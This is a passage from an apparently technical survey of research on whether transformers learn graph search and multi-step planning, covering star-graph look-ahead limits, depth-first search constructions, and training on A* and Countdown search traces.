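In the experiments by Roy and Saparov, the network learns a single graph and can compare coordinates instead of following paths, so the number of layers does not limit distance in the same way. Unlike degree counting, this shortcut gives correct answers for every pair of nodes in the graph, so success depends on whether training finds the coordinates.

Two-dimensional grids were easy for the networks, whose accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100% for graphs of 50 to 800 points. Grids with more dimensions were harder, and so were graphs made of many separate chains. With 100 points in one or five chains, the networks were almost perfect, but accuracy fell with 10, 15 and 20 chains.

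For ten chains, accuracy was about 60% with 50 points, about 80% with 100 and close to 100% with 200 or more. According to the paper, at least two thirds of the test pairs had no path between them, so a network that always answered "no" would have scored above 60%.

Extra width helped on two-dimensional grids but made little difference on five-dimensional ones. On ten chains of ten points, wider networks did no better on unseen pairs, and their test loss increased. Enlarging the graph from 100 to 400 points helped much more, both for grids with more dimensions and for graphs with more chains. A larger graph provides more training pairs, and with ten chains it also connects each point to 39 others instead of 9. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

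The paper attributes the difficulty with chains to the lack of a simple system of coordinates. By its own definition, however, two coordinates are enough:

```
A (1,4) → B (2,5) → C (3,6)
D (4,1) → E (5,2) → F (6,3)
```

As on a grid, A leads to C because neither coordinate decreases, but not to F, because the second coordinate drops from 4 to 3. The same method works for any number of chains if the first coordinate numbers the chains in one order and the second in the reverse order. The networks that learned two-dimensional grids could probably have represented this arrangement, but on the small chain graphs they lacked enough evidence, or the right kind of training, to find it.

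### Depth-first search in two layers

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* studies a network that writes out a depth-first search of a directed graph, one move per forward pass. The paper's computer-checked proofs cover what such a network can represent and one case of what it can learn.

The first result concerns networks with a single layer. The input lists each arrow as two tokens, its source followed by its target. Suppose exactly one arrow leaves the current point and the network only has to name its target. The target token contains no information about the source, so a single attention layer cannot pick out the right target directly. It has to bring information about all the arrows to the position where it answers.

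The proof turns this into a problem for two people. One knows a list of M yes-or-no answers, encoded in the targets, and the other knows which answer is needed, encoded in the sources. If the first person can send only one message, without knowing which answer the second needs, the message must contain about M bits. An attention layer can deliver only about

heads × width × precision

bits to one position, where precision is the number of bits per stored number. This product must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of arrows, which can be on the order of N² in a graph of N points. The bound depends on the input format. If one token contained both ends of an arrow, a single layer could match the source and copy the target.

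With two layers, a product on the order of N log N is enough for the full search. The saving is in how much information each layer must deliver to one position, not in the number of parameters or the running time. In the first layer, every token copies information from the one before it, so each target is now stored with its source. The second layer has two attention heads:

- The forward head adds 2 to the score of every point that an arrow from the current point leads to, and subtracts 2 for each earlier visit to a point.
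- The backtracking head adds 1 to the score of the point from which the search first reached the current one. Completed trips to other points and back cancel out.

If a head's total is negative, it counts as zero. Suppose the search is at A in a graph with arrows from R to A, from A to B and from A to C.

| Moves so far | Score of B | Score of C | Score of R | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, A | 2 | 2 | 1 | B or C |
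| R, A, B, A | 0 | 2 | 1 | C |
| R, A, B, A, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 | R |

The network goes back only when it has no unvisited point to move to. It explores alternatives by visiting them and cannot determine in advance which branch leads to the goal.

### Adding look-ahead

Further layers can supply that information. For k layers, with k at least 3, the paper constructs a network that checks before each move which options lie on a path to the goal of at most

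L = 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps. This gives a look-ahead horizon of 2 with three layers, 3 with four, 5 with five and 9 with six. The horizon grows more slowly than Ye and colleagues' limit partly because three of the layers do other work, such as copying the arrows, finding each point's neighbours and choosing the move. Each of the remaining layers doubles the distance covered by the check.

The check shows only whether a point is close enough to the goal, not how close it is. If several unvisited points pass, the network picks the one with the lowest number, even if another is closer. For example, suppose u has arrows to v and to the goal, and v has one to the goal. If the horizon is 2 and v has a lower number than the goal, the network goes through v and takes two moves instead of one. The paper also calculates how much look-ahead would shorten a search in the worst case, but only for a stricter rule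 that always chooses the option nearest the goal. The construction does not implement that rule.

It also relies on attention that lets every position read the whole input, whereas most language models let a position read only what comes before it. The network's width grows with the number of points. The precision it needs grows too, because it stores counts of paths that can become very large. The proof allows the number of bits per stored number to double with each doubling layer, so the longer horizon requires more precision as well as more layers.

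### Learning from curated traces

The learning theorem covers only the two-layer search without look-ahead. It fixes the first layer and most of the second in advance, including the parts that copy information and subtract visited points. Training adjusts only the matrices that determine which tokens each head attends to.

Every training example uses the same graph with its points renumbered. A short chain leads to a central point, and arrows lead from there to several others. The written search visits each of these in turn, returning to the centre after each one, and then goes back along the chain. Training averages over all possible renumberings, so no point number has a special role.

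The paper proves that, under these conditions, gradient descent in the limit of very small steps learns a search that works on every directed graph with the same number of points, including graphs with loops. Over training time t, the strength of the forward head grows roughly as 2 log t and the strength of the backtracking head as log t, so moving to an unvisited point comes to take priority over going back. Learning from one graph shape is enough because the fixed parts already contain much of the procedure.

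The theorem also requires the starting values to be small and certain entries to differ slightly. If all entries start equal, the backtracking head may never become active in exact arithmetic, depending on what slope the software assigns to ReLU at zero. In practice, rounding errors or random sampling of the training examples are enough to activate it.

The results of an experiment with 16 points closely match the predicted growth rates. The researchers tested the network on 64,325 search positions, mostly from 300 random graphs. It learned to backtrack correctly within about 100 training steps, and most forward moves were correct after about 800. But when an arrow also led back to the point the search had come from, both heads raised that point's score, and the network needed about 360,000 steps to choose the unvisited point reliably.

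The paper does not report training the deeper networks with look-ahead, so its formula for L describes what they can represent. The transformers that learned path merging are separate evidence that training can find this kind of doubling computation.

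## Star graphs and the limits of discovering a plan

When a network trains on a mixture of easy and hard graphs, it can learn to handle short paths first and then extend the same method to longer ones. Researchers can remove the easier examples by training a network only on star graphs of a single shape, which all require the same amount of look-ahead. The network then has to learn the whole multi-step method at once.

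### A puzzle with one decision

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced the star graph as a minimal test of planning. It has k branches of m points each, not counting the start. Here k and m are both 3, the start is 5 and the goal is 4:

```
5 → 7 → 2 → 9
5 → 1 → 8 → 4
5 → 6 → 3 → 0
```

The network receives the nine links in random order, together with the start and the goal. The only real decision is the first step, which should be 1. The points get new numbers in every puzzle, and all the branches have the same length, so nothing near the start distinguishes the right branch from the others. A network that picks a neighbour of the start at random is right one time in k. To do better, it has to determine that 1 leads to 4, which gives the puzzle a look-ahead of m.

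A network can solve the puzzle by following the branches outwards until one reaches the goal, or by working backwards from 4 to 8 and then to 1. Working backwards is easier because each point has only one predecessor, so the network doesn't have to compare branches. Success on star graphs therefore shows that a network computes several steps ahead, but not that it searches.

A network could also solve very small star graphs by memorising. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that it could learn the answer's position for every possible order of the links, whatever numbers the points have. A graph with two branches of three points each has six links, which can be listed in only 720 orders. With five such branches, there are more than a trillion orders.

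### How the visible path absorbs the feedback

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to write the whole path. In ordinary next-token training, a network is given all the earlier points of the correct path when it predicts the next one. For the path 5, 1, 8, 4, it is given 5 and 1 when it predicts 8. Only one link leads outwards from 1, so the network can look up the answer without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

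Once the network has learned this lookup, it gets only the first point wrong. Finding that point requires a chain of lookups back from the goal, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong, so a network that has learned most of the chain scores no better than one that guesses. If training has to pick each of l operations from C candidates, only one of the Cˡ possible combinations is rewarded. With ten candidates and four operations, that is one in 10,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the argument weakens if a network tends to repeat the same operation, because there are then only C possibilities. Star graphs need the same lookup at every step, so they may be easier than the formula suggests.

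For each graph shape, the researchers trained networks on 200,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles solved by GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model.

| Branches | Look-ahead | Ordinary training | First point only | Correct path hidden | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 19 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
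| 10 | 4 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |

With ordinary training, the model did no better than chance, and neither did a small transformer trained from scratch or Mamba, a recurrent network. To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained networks a random first point. The networks followed that branch to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

Training on the first point alone also failed, so removing the shortcut was not enough for the network to learn the task. The shortcut does harm by using up the feedback from the later points, which could have taught the network the intermediate lookups. Replacing the visible points of the correct path with dummy symbols restores that feedback, because the network then has to predict the entire path from the graph. The network learned the points near the goal before those near the start, which suggests that it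 was building the path backwards. However, the method was not reliable, since the small transformer learned only the simplest graph this way and Mamba learned none.

Having the network write the path backwards worked in almost every case, but it removes the need to look ahead. The network starts with the goal and finds each next point by looking up the predecessor of the one it just wrote.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that a milder change is enough. They added outputs that predict later points along with the next one, and used only the ordinary output when testing. On star graphs with two branches, a look-ahead of four and 500,000 training examples, predicting one extra point raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. They also tested binary trees, where the path forks at every point and the shortcut no longer works. Ordinary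 training made some progress there, but the extra predictions still helped in most settings, so their benefit doesn't come only from blocking the shortcut.

The explanation comes from a simplified two-layer network and a look-ahead of two. The extra output reads the first layer directly and is trained to predict the goal, so the first layer learns to attend to it. The second layer then only has to find the link that leads there. In ordinary training, the first layer gets feedback only through the second, which initially averages over all positions, and the resulting signal pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal. The proof fixes several parts of the network in advance and covers a case that needs just one backward lookup, so it gives little indication of where ordinary transformers should start to fail.

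### Which feedback makes the task learnable

Bachmann and Nagarajan took the failure as a warning about next-token training in general, and suggested that it might extend to tasks such as plotting a story. Arvid Frydenlund disputed this in two papers. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024), Frydenlund first repeated the experiment with 11 random seeds for each setting. No run succeeded, even when the network had to name only the first point.

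Every run with two to five branches succeeded when the input was changed so that the links of each branch stayed together and in order, and the goal came before the graph. But this arrangement puts the first point at a fixed distance from the goal in the text, so the network can find it by position alone. Fully shuffling the links removes this shortcut, and at least 91% of runs still succeeded when every position could read the whole input instead of only the part before it. These networks also had extra layers and training examples that paired the same graph with different goals. Frydenlund also proved that a transformer whose positions read only earlier text can represent a solution, so such transformers fail because they do not learn it.

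Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got these transformers to learn the task. A supply of 100 million fresh puzzles was not enough by itself, even for two branches and a look-ahead of four. On small star graphs, each of the following changes led to success:

- hiding or replacing some points of the visible path during training
- having the network rank all the remaining points of the path at each step
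- training on graphs that fork several times along the way, then testing on star graphs
- placing the goal anywhere along a branch instead of at its end
- mixing branches of different lengths

The last two changes leave the shortcut fully available, so it cannot be the whole explanation. According to Frydenlund, all five changes work because they divide the problem into smaller versions of itself. If the goal can be anywhere on a branch, some puzzles need only one or two steps, and the network can build on what it learns from them. This also explains why Saparov and colleagues succeeded with mixed look-aheads. But every method became less reliable with more or longer branches, and results also depended on other details of the setup. Random goal positions worked in only 3 of 20 runs when Frydenlund went back to a fixed training set, a wider range of numbers for the points, and a goal placed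 after the graph in the input.

In another variant, the network first had to write the first point of every branch next to that branch's end point. It identified both sets of points but could not pair them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Since this step involves no choice between branches, Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty is in reconstructing the branches, not in planning. But reconstruction and planning are hard to separate, because a solver that searches has to connect each first move to where it leads. The result suggests that networks have trouble evaluating their options rather than choosing among them.

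Ordinary training can succeed on puzzles of one fixed shape if the model sees enough data and is trained to predict the graph description as well as the path. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, trained transformers this way on up to 50 million fresh star graphs. Accuracy rose in two jumps separated by a long plateau. The researchers attribute the first jump to learning single lookups and the second to combining them. The number of puzzles needed grew steeply with graph size. When only the path was scored, learning was much slower or stalled. The researchers suggest that predicting the description makes the network represent the graph's structure, but they have not worked out exactly how it helps.

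Trainin and colleagues also trained diffusion models, which can fill in the points of the path in any order. These models worked backwards from the goal and needed far fewer examples. Trainin and colleagues describe this as an efficient shortcut and say that the models did not learn to look ahead.

### One graph memorised in the weights

A network can also learn to choose the right branch if it is trained and tested on the same star graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), the graph never appears in the input, so the network has to store it in its parameters. The researchers train the network on every link separately and on the full paths to some of the end points. They then give it an end point whose full path was not in the training data and ask for the path from the start.

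Ordinary next-token training succeeded on paths of 6 to 10 steps. In a harder version, the network trained on the separate links and on 75% of the paths, with only the first point of each path as the target. On graphs of up to 50,000 points, it still predicted the first point of the other 25% far more often than chance, in some cases with 100% accuracy. Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument implies that this should have been extremely difficult, because the network received no feedback on the steps in between.

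The explanation lies in how the network stores the graph. It represents each point u by a list of numbers Φ(u), called an embedding. If the embeddings were arbitrary labels, the network would have to keep the links in a separate table and look them up one after another. Instead, training arranges the embeddings so that

Φ(u) · Φ(v)

tends to be large when u and v are close in the graph, even if they never appeared together in training. Points on the same branch end up near one another. To choose the first step, the network only has to find the neighbour of the start whose embedding is most similar to that of the goal, which takes one comparison however long the branch is.

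The network failed when Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings to prevent this arrangement. The arrangement also appeared in networks trained only on separate links, so it does not depend on practice at finding paths. The researchers do not know why training produces it rather than a plain table, which gradient descent finds sooner. The arrangement resembles the coordinates that networks used on memorised grids and the distances that the deep robot agents learned. In the ordinary star task, every graph is new, so networks can't use this solution.

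### Training at a single look-ahead

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far ahead a network can learn to look without help from easier puzzles. The network had to output only the first point of the path, in a single forward pass, and received feedback only on whether that point was right. This final-answer supervision leaves out the rest of the path, so the Clever Hans shortcut cannot arise, but the network also gets no feedback on its intermediate lookups.

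The researchers started with a look-ahead of three, because a solver can handle two by naming the point next to the goal. They trained separate copies of each model on graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. If any copy beat chance, they went back to the original model and trained it on puzzles with a look-ahead one step longer. Each copy trained on only one combination of branch count and look-ahead.

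Chance depends on the number of branches, so they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Skill rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten. A model counted as having learned a look-ahead if, for at least one number of branches, guessing had at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring as high as the model did.

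| Model | Training puzzles per setting | Longest look-ahead learned |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 7 |

The small transformer started from random parameters. The Qwen models and GPT-4o had already been trained on large amounts of text, and Xu and colleagues fine-tuned them, continuing their training on star graphs. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they put three solved puzzles of the same shape in its prompt (few-shot prompting) and switched off its written reasoning. Without those examples, GPT-5.4 reached a look-ahead of five.

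With a look-ahead of three, the small transformer solved graphs with two to five branches, and memorised link orders cannot explain the five-branch result. With a look-ahead of four, it did no better than chance with any number of branches. Its success at three does not contradict Bachmann and Nagarajan's results, because their shortest branches had a look-ahead of four.

### Two stages of learning

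The small transformer usually learned in two stages. It first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which brought its accuracy to chance level. Its accuracy on new puzzles then either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at chance while the network memorised its training puzzles. Xu and colleagues interpret the jump as the discovery of a complete strategy.

The two stages separate the effect of more branches from that of a longer look-ahead. With ten branches, the small transformer did not finish even the first stage. With fewer branches and a look-ahead of four, it finished the first stage but not the second. The fine-tuned language models always completed the first stage and solved ten-branch graphs with a look-ahead of three. Scale thus helped more with the number of branches than with the look-ahead. Total graph size does not explain the failures, since GPT-4o solved a graph with 31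 points and a look-ahead of three but failed on one with 13 points and a look-ahead of six.

Xu and colleagues also enlarged the small transformer, changing one feature at a time and keeping the number of training puzzles at 100,000. They increased its layers from 8 to 16 and 32, its attention heads from 1 to as many as 8, and its width from 128 to as much as 512. None of these versions learned a look-ahead of four, and some of those with more width or more heads did worse at three. Eight layers should be enough to work back four steps, even at one step per layer, so depth was probably not the problem.

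To see which strategy the small transformer had found, Xu and colleagues measured how much of its attention to the graph fell on the correct branch. In the settings where it failed, the share was about 1/k, as it would be if attention were spread evenly across the k branches. When it solved graphs with three or more branches, the share was well above that. In the clearest cases with four and five branches, the early layers attended to the goal and later layers attended to points progressively closer to the start. This suggests that the network works backwards, but the researchers did not alter the attention to test whether the answer depends on it.

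### Running a strategy beyond its training

The fine-tuned language models could often apply what they had learned to longer branches. Xu and colleagues took the version of each model that had mastered its hardest setting and tested it, without further training, on look-aheads from 3 to 10. Qwen3-32B, trained only on a look-ahead of five, stayed above chance up to eight. The paper gives eight as the overall maximum, but it also reports that GPT-4o managed four steps more than in training, which would imply nine. Models trained directly on look-aheads of six, seven or eight never rose above chance. At least some models can therefore carry out a strategy at lengths where they cannot learn it through direct training.

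In many errors on longer branches, the model named a point on the correct branch other than the first, as if it had worked back from the goal and stopped too soon. Such errors made up 95% of the mistakes of Qwen2.5-7B, the only fine-tuned model that did not generalise to longer branches. It trained at a look-ahead of three, the shortest in the test, so it may have learned to go back a fixed number of steps. That explanation does not fit the models trained at four or five, because they also solved shorter branches almost perfectly. They must have some way of detecting when they have reached the start.

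The task became easy when Xu and colleagues trained the language models to write the path backwards from the goal to the first point. The models learned within about 20 training updates and solved puzzles with a look-ahead of 20 almost perfectly. This method is essentially Bachmann and Nagarajan's reversed path. The result shows that the individual lookups are simple, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the model also gets a new forward pass for every step.

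In a further experiment, the researchers taught the small transformer to write out the backward path, then removed the written steps one at a time until it gave only the answer. With two branches, the network could then solve look-aheads of up to six in a single forward pass, twice as many steps as it could learn directly. A network of this size can therefore represent the longer computation, but direct training did not find it. With three or more branches, the method did not get past a look-ahead of three, perhaps because such a small network cannot handle the larger graphs.

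### Discovery and execution

Xu and colleagues use these results to distinguish discovering a strategy, which means finding a multi-step method during training, from executing it afterwards. The limits in the table are mainly limits on discovery under final-answer supervision.

This distinction explains both the star-graph failures and the success of small transformers on mixed look-aheads of up to 20. Training on a mixture reinforces a partly learned method because it solves the short puzzles, but when every puzzle has a look-ahead of six, training does not reinforce a network's ability to work back three steps reliably. Frydenlund's successful changes have the same effect as a mixture, and his explanation based on smaller subproblems predates the one by Xu and colleagues.

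Models are also limited in how long a plan they can execute, since every model eventually failed as the branches got longer. Xu and colleagues argue that if models cannot discover long internal computations, they will have to write out complex reasoning, where people can monitor it. That conclusion holds only if the limit on discovery also applies to other tasks and other kinds of training.

### How firm the ceiling is

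Unlike most real problems, the star graph offers no partial clues that a learner could use to build up a strategy gradually. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it rules out shortcuts and leaves only multi-step computation. But it also makes the feedback as uninformative as possible, so the same models might discover longer computations in tasks that reward partial progress. In another respect the task is easy, because the path back from the goal never forks, so a puzzle that forks in both directions would be a better test of search.

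A more serious problem for the comparison between models is that they were trained on different amounts of data. The small transformer was trained on 100,000 puzzles 500 times each, the 32-billion-parameter models on 2,000 puzzles once each, and GPT-4o on 100 puzzles ten times each. The finding that scale adds only two steps therefore comes from comparing large models that had little training on star graphs with a small one that had far more. GPT-4o could also handle a look-ahead of four before any fine-tuning, so training on star graphs may have extended an existing strategy rather than produced a new one.

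Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would help, because a single extra step takes a model from nearly perfect accuracy to chance. In the experiments by Trainin and colleagues, however, accuracy stayed on a plateau for a long time before it jumped, and a run that stopped on the plateau would have looked like a complete failure. But Frydenlund's networks failed at a look-ahead of four even with 100 million fresh puzzles. The main difference may be that Trainin and colleagues also scored predictions of the graph description. No one has yet measured how the ceiling for the larger models changes with the amount of data.

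The results are also uneven in ways that a fixed ceiling does not explain. At a look-ahead of five, Qwen3-32B solved graphs with four and five branches but not those with two, three or ten, and GPT-4o failed only on graphs with four. At a look-ahead of four, Qwen3-8B failed only on graphs with two branches. These failures on smaller graphs by models that solved larger ones suggest that chance in training plays a part. Xu and colleagues report only one score for each setting, so repeated runs might raise some of the maximum values.

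The significance test is stricter for the GPT models, because the researchers tested them on 100 puzzles per setting instead of 2,048. With two branches, a GPT model needed 72% of its answers right to pass, while a Qwen model needed only about 55%. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 failed the test at a look-ahead of six. Yet its skill was between 0.10 and 0.23 for every number of branches, and in total it solved just over 200 of 500 puzzles, where guessing would solve about 138. Its ability declines gradually, and the point at which it counts as zero depends partly on the number of puzzles tested.

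The largest gap in the evidence is that no one outside OpenAI could fine-tune GPT-5.4. In every other model where the researchers tried both methods, fine-tuning reached at least as long a look-ahead as prompting with examples. They therefore treat a look-ahead of seven as a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 could discover.

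## Networks trained to write their search out

Long star graphs became easy for language models that wrote out the path, received feedback on every step, and ran a new forward pass for each one. The extra passes let a network do more consecutive computations than its depth would otherwise allow. An eight-layer network can apply at most eight layers in a row before it writes its first token, but up to 800 while it writes 100 tokens, if the tokens carry intermediate results forward.

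Researchers have trained networks on text that records the steps of a search algorithm, to teach them search directly. Search-like output is expected after such training, so it is difficult to tell whether the network is searching or only reproducing what a search looks like.

### Learning from the traces of A*

A* keeps a list of squares it has discovered but not yet examined, and always examines the one with the lowest

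f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the distance to the goal, here the Manhattan distance. In the small maze below, letters mark the open squares.

```
######
#Sab##
#c####
#defG#
######
```

Every open square has f = 5, so A* ranks a and c equally. If it breaks ties in favour of the top row, it examines S, a and b, reaches a dead end at b, and then follows squares c, d, e and f to the goal. A trace records each discovery and examination with its g and h, including the detour to b, while the answer alone is the path S, c, d, e, f, G.

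Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers from scratch on A* search traces followed by answers, or on answers only. In mazes, the smallest network trained on traces, with 15 million parameters, beat a much larger one trained on answers only. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the answer-only networks became much worse, while the trace-trained networks still performed well. The answer-only networks also declined faster as the mazes grew. The size of the trace-trained networks mattered only with the smallest training set, 50,000 mazes. When A* broke ties by a fixed rule, the trace-trained networks reproduced its whole trace, often thousands of tokens long, without error in more than 90% of new mazes.

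The advantage was smaller in Sokoban. The table shows the percentage of 200 new puzzles that each network solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Parameters (millions) | Training text | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Answers | 90.3 | 86.8 |
| 45 | Traces | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| 45 | Traces, then three rounds of shortening | 95.5 | 93.7 |
| 175 | Answers | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| 175 | Traces | 95.2 | 93.2 |
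| 757 | Answers | 96.5 | 92.2 |

At 175 million parameters, training on traces helped the network find the best solution more often, but it didn't help it find any solution more often. The puzzles were also fairly easy, with two boxes on a 7 × 7 board, and Lehnert and colleagues left out those whose traces were longer than 10,000 tokens.

Trace training's advantage in mazes may come partly from comparison with a weak baseline. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) used the same maze data but trained a network to predict several steps of the route instead of only the next one. With 8 million parameters and no traces, this network solved 85.5% of 30 × 30 mazes, while an answer-only network almost twice as large, trained on next-token prediction, solved 13.3%. Multi-step prediction also beat trace training on 100,000 mazes. Writing out the search is therefore not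 the only way to improve the poor feedback that next-token training gives on answers, as the star-graph experiments with extra predictions also suggest.

### Traces with mistakes in them

Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 74, 24, 36 and 44 and a target of 18, one solution is 74 − 44 = 30, then 36 − 24 = 12, then 30 − 12 = 18. Each operation replaces two numbers with one, so four numbers allow 24 choices at the first step, 12 at the second and 4 at the third, or 1,152 sequences in all. Most first moves look about equally promising until the solver follows them up.

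In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) generated 500,000 traces with 12 search strategies. The strategies were all versions of breadth-first or depth-first search that used simple heuristics to discard unpromising branches. Only 57% of the traces reached the target. A network with 250 million parameters trained on these traces solved 51.3% of new puzzles. The same network trained instead on 500,000 correct solutions, with no wrong turns, solved 25.7%.

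The traces record each position, each move back to an earlier one and each check against the target, but not the heuristic scores or the reasons for discarding a branch, which the network had to work out internally. Its choices did not closely follow any one of the 12 strategies, and it made about two arithmetic errors per trace. But the search network had many attempts at each puzzle in the comparison, because a correct solution anywhere in its trace counted as success, while the other network had only one attempt.

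Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) removed this imbalance in computation in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They let a network trained on solutions sample many separate answers, using as much computation as a network trained on depth-first traces used for one long search. The solution-trained network now did better at Countdown, while the trace-trained one did better at Sudoku. Sampling many answers works only if something can check them, which is easy in both games.

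The quality of the demonstrations explains much of the difference. The depth-first program that the trace-trained network imitated solved 57% of the Countdown puzzles but about 98% of the Sudoku boards. In Countdown, enlarging this network from 3 to 144 million parameters did not improve it, because it already came close to the program's success rate. The solution-trained network did improve with size, and it solved most puzzles within ten attempts. When the traces left out the last search step, the trace-trained network did roughly as well as the solution-trained one. Training a network to write out every step can therefore keep it from doing steps internally that it is capable of doing.

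Shorter search traces are not always better demonstrations. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned language models with one and three billion parameters on search traces for logic problems. On the smaller search spaces, traces of A* worked better than traces of Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores without estimating the remaining distance. On the larger ones, Dijkstra's longer traces gave the highest accuracy, and traces guided by the true remaining distance did poorly. A search that knows the true distance rarely takes a wrong turn, so its trace doesn't show how to find the right path, and a network trained on it faces much the same problem as one trained on answers alone.

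### Improving on the demonstrations

A network that only imitates should do no better than its examples. Lehnert and colleagues tried to get past that limit by training a Sokoban network on traces with random tie-breaking, so that it could write different searches for the same puzzle. They sampled 32 traces from the network for each training puzzle and kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution, if it was shorter than the original trace. They then fine-tuned the network on the new set and repeated this twice. The final network, Searchformer, wrote traces 26.8% shorter on average than those of A* for the puzzles it solved optimally.

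A network could write a shorter trace on a new puzzle by using a better heuristic, one that predicts which positions are not worth examining. It could also leave out entries that a real search would need. Lehnert and colleagues scored the solutions but did not check whether each shortened trace was a valid search, so we can't tell from the reduced length alone which explanation is correct.

In 2024, Gandhi and colleagues looked for newly solved puzzles instead. They fine-tuned their network on its own successful traces, or with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short ones, which raised accuracy by five or six percentage points. The improved networks solved about 36% of a sample of training puzzles whose original trace had failed. But each of those traces came from one strategy, and another of the 12 strategies might have succeeded. In a stricter test, the networks solved about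 4% of 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 could solve. This goes beyond the demonstrations, although it is a modest achievement because trying all 1,152 sequences would solve any solvable puzzle.

Qin and colleagues found a larger gain. After reinforcement learning on puzzles it had already seen, their trace-trained Countdown network solved nearly 70% of new ones, compared with 57% for the program that wrote its traces. The puzzles it could solve with a given number of mistakes also overlapped less with the program's. Imitating the program had limited the network's search, but it also gave reinforcement learning a search method to improve. The solution-trained network improved too, to just over 40% on a single attempt, but its answers became less varied and sampling more of them stopped helping.

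### Priming a model to backtrack

Reinforcement learning does not improve all models equally. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used it to train two language models of about three billion parameters on Countdown in the same way, for 250 steps each. Both started with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

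The researchers used another language model to count four habits in the written reasoning: checking results, backtracking from failed attempts, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training began, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only habits that already occur in some successful attempts, so the researchers suspected that Llama showed these too rarely to build on.

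To test this, they first fine-tuned, or "primed", the models on small sets of Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five sets contained backtracking, alone or combined with other habits. After priming on these sets, Llama improved at least as much as Qwen during training. When the models were primed with all four habits, training strengthened backtracking and checking, while the other two faded. Two control sets removed the reasoning or replaced it with placeholder text of the same length. Llama stayed at 30% to 35% with both, so longer output alone was not enough to produce the improvement.

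In another condition, every priming example ended in a wrong answer but still showed the checking and backtracking. Llama did just as well with these as with correct examples. Learning to try and reject options, a behavior the reward could then tune, evidently mattered more than having correct solutions to copy.

All five reasoning sets included backtracking, so the priming experiment does not compare it with ordinary step-by-step working. A second experiment comes closer to that comparison. The researchers selected mathematical web pages with many of the four habits or with very few, and had a model rewrite both sets in the same question-and-reasoning format. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other. Only the model trained on the set rich in these habits caught up with Qwen. This is evidence that the habits helped cause the improvement, at least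 in one game and for one small model. The priming supplied part of a strategy that reinforcement learning had failed to discover.

### Searching a tree that reveals itself

In mazes and Countdown, the network has to generate the options, judge them and choose among them. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests only the choosing. The network explores a hidden tree. Whenever it picks a point, the environment reveals the branches below it and a noisy estimate of the reward there. The network can then pick any point it has discovered but not visited, for up to 50 steps. The main trees had two branches at each point, a depth of six and eight rewarded end points.

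Kim and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers from scratch, each on traces of one search strategy. Some strategies choose directly among the unvisited points, at random or by taking the one whose parent had the best estimate. Others start at the root and choose a branch at every fork. The most elaborate of these, UCT, favours branches with high average rewards but gives extra weight to those it has rarely tried.

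On new trees and small mazes, the transformers closely matched the success rates and speed of the strategies they had copied. Kim and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each network and its model strategy gave to every possible next point. These agreed well for the direct strategies but much less for those that walk down from the root. The traces for the root-walking strategies recorded only the final choice of each walk, so the network had to compute several decisions in one forward pass. Some of the mismatch may be harmless, because the order of certain visits hardly affects the outcome, but it shows that a network can match a strategy's results without following the same procedure.

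The networks also performed well on searches somewhat longer than the 50 steps used in training, on mazes with fewer walls and on trees with fewer rewards. Performance fell as the tests moved further from the training conditions, and deeper trees were the hardest change. Kim and colleagues suspect that limited network capacity and short contexts caused the decline. The text listed all unvisited points again at every step, so the networks didn't have to keep track of which options remained open. The networks that wrote depth-first searches of graphs had to find those options themselves, and had trouble doing so on large graphs.

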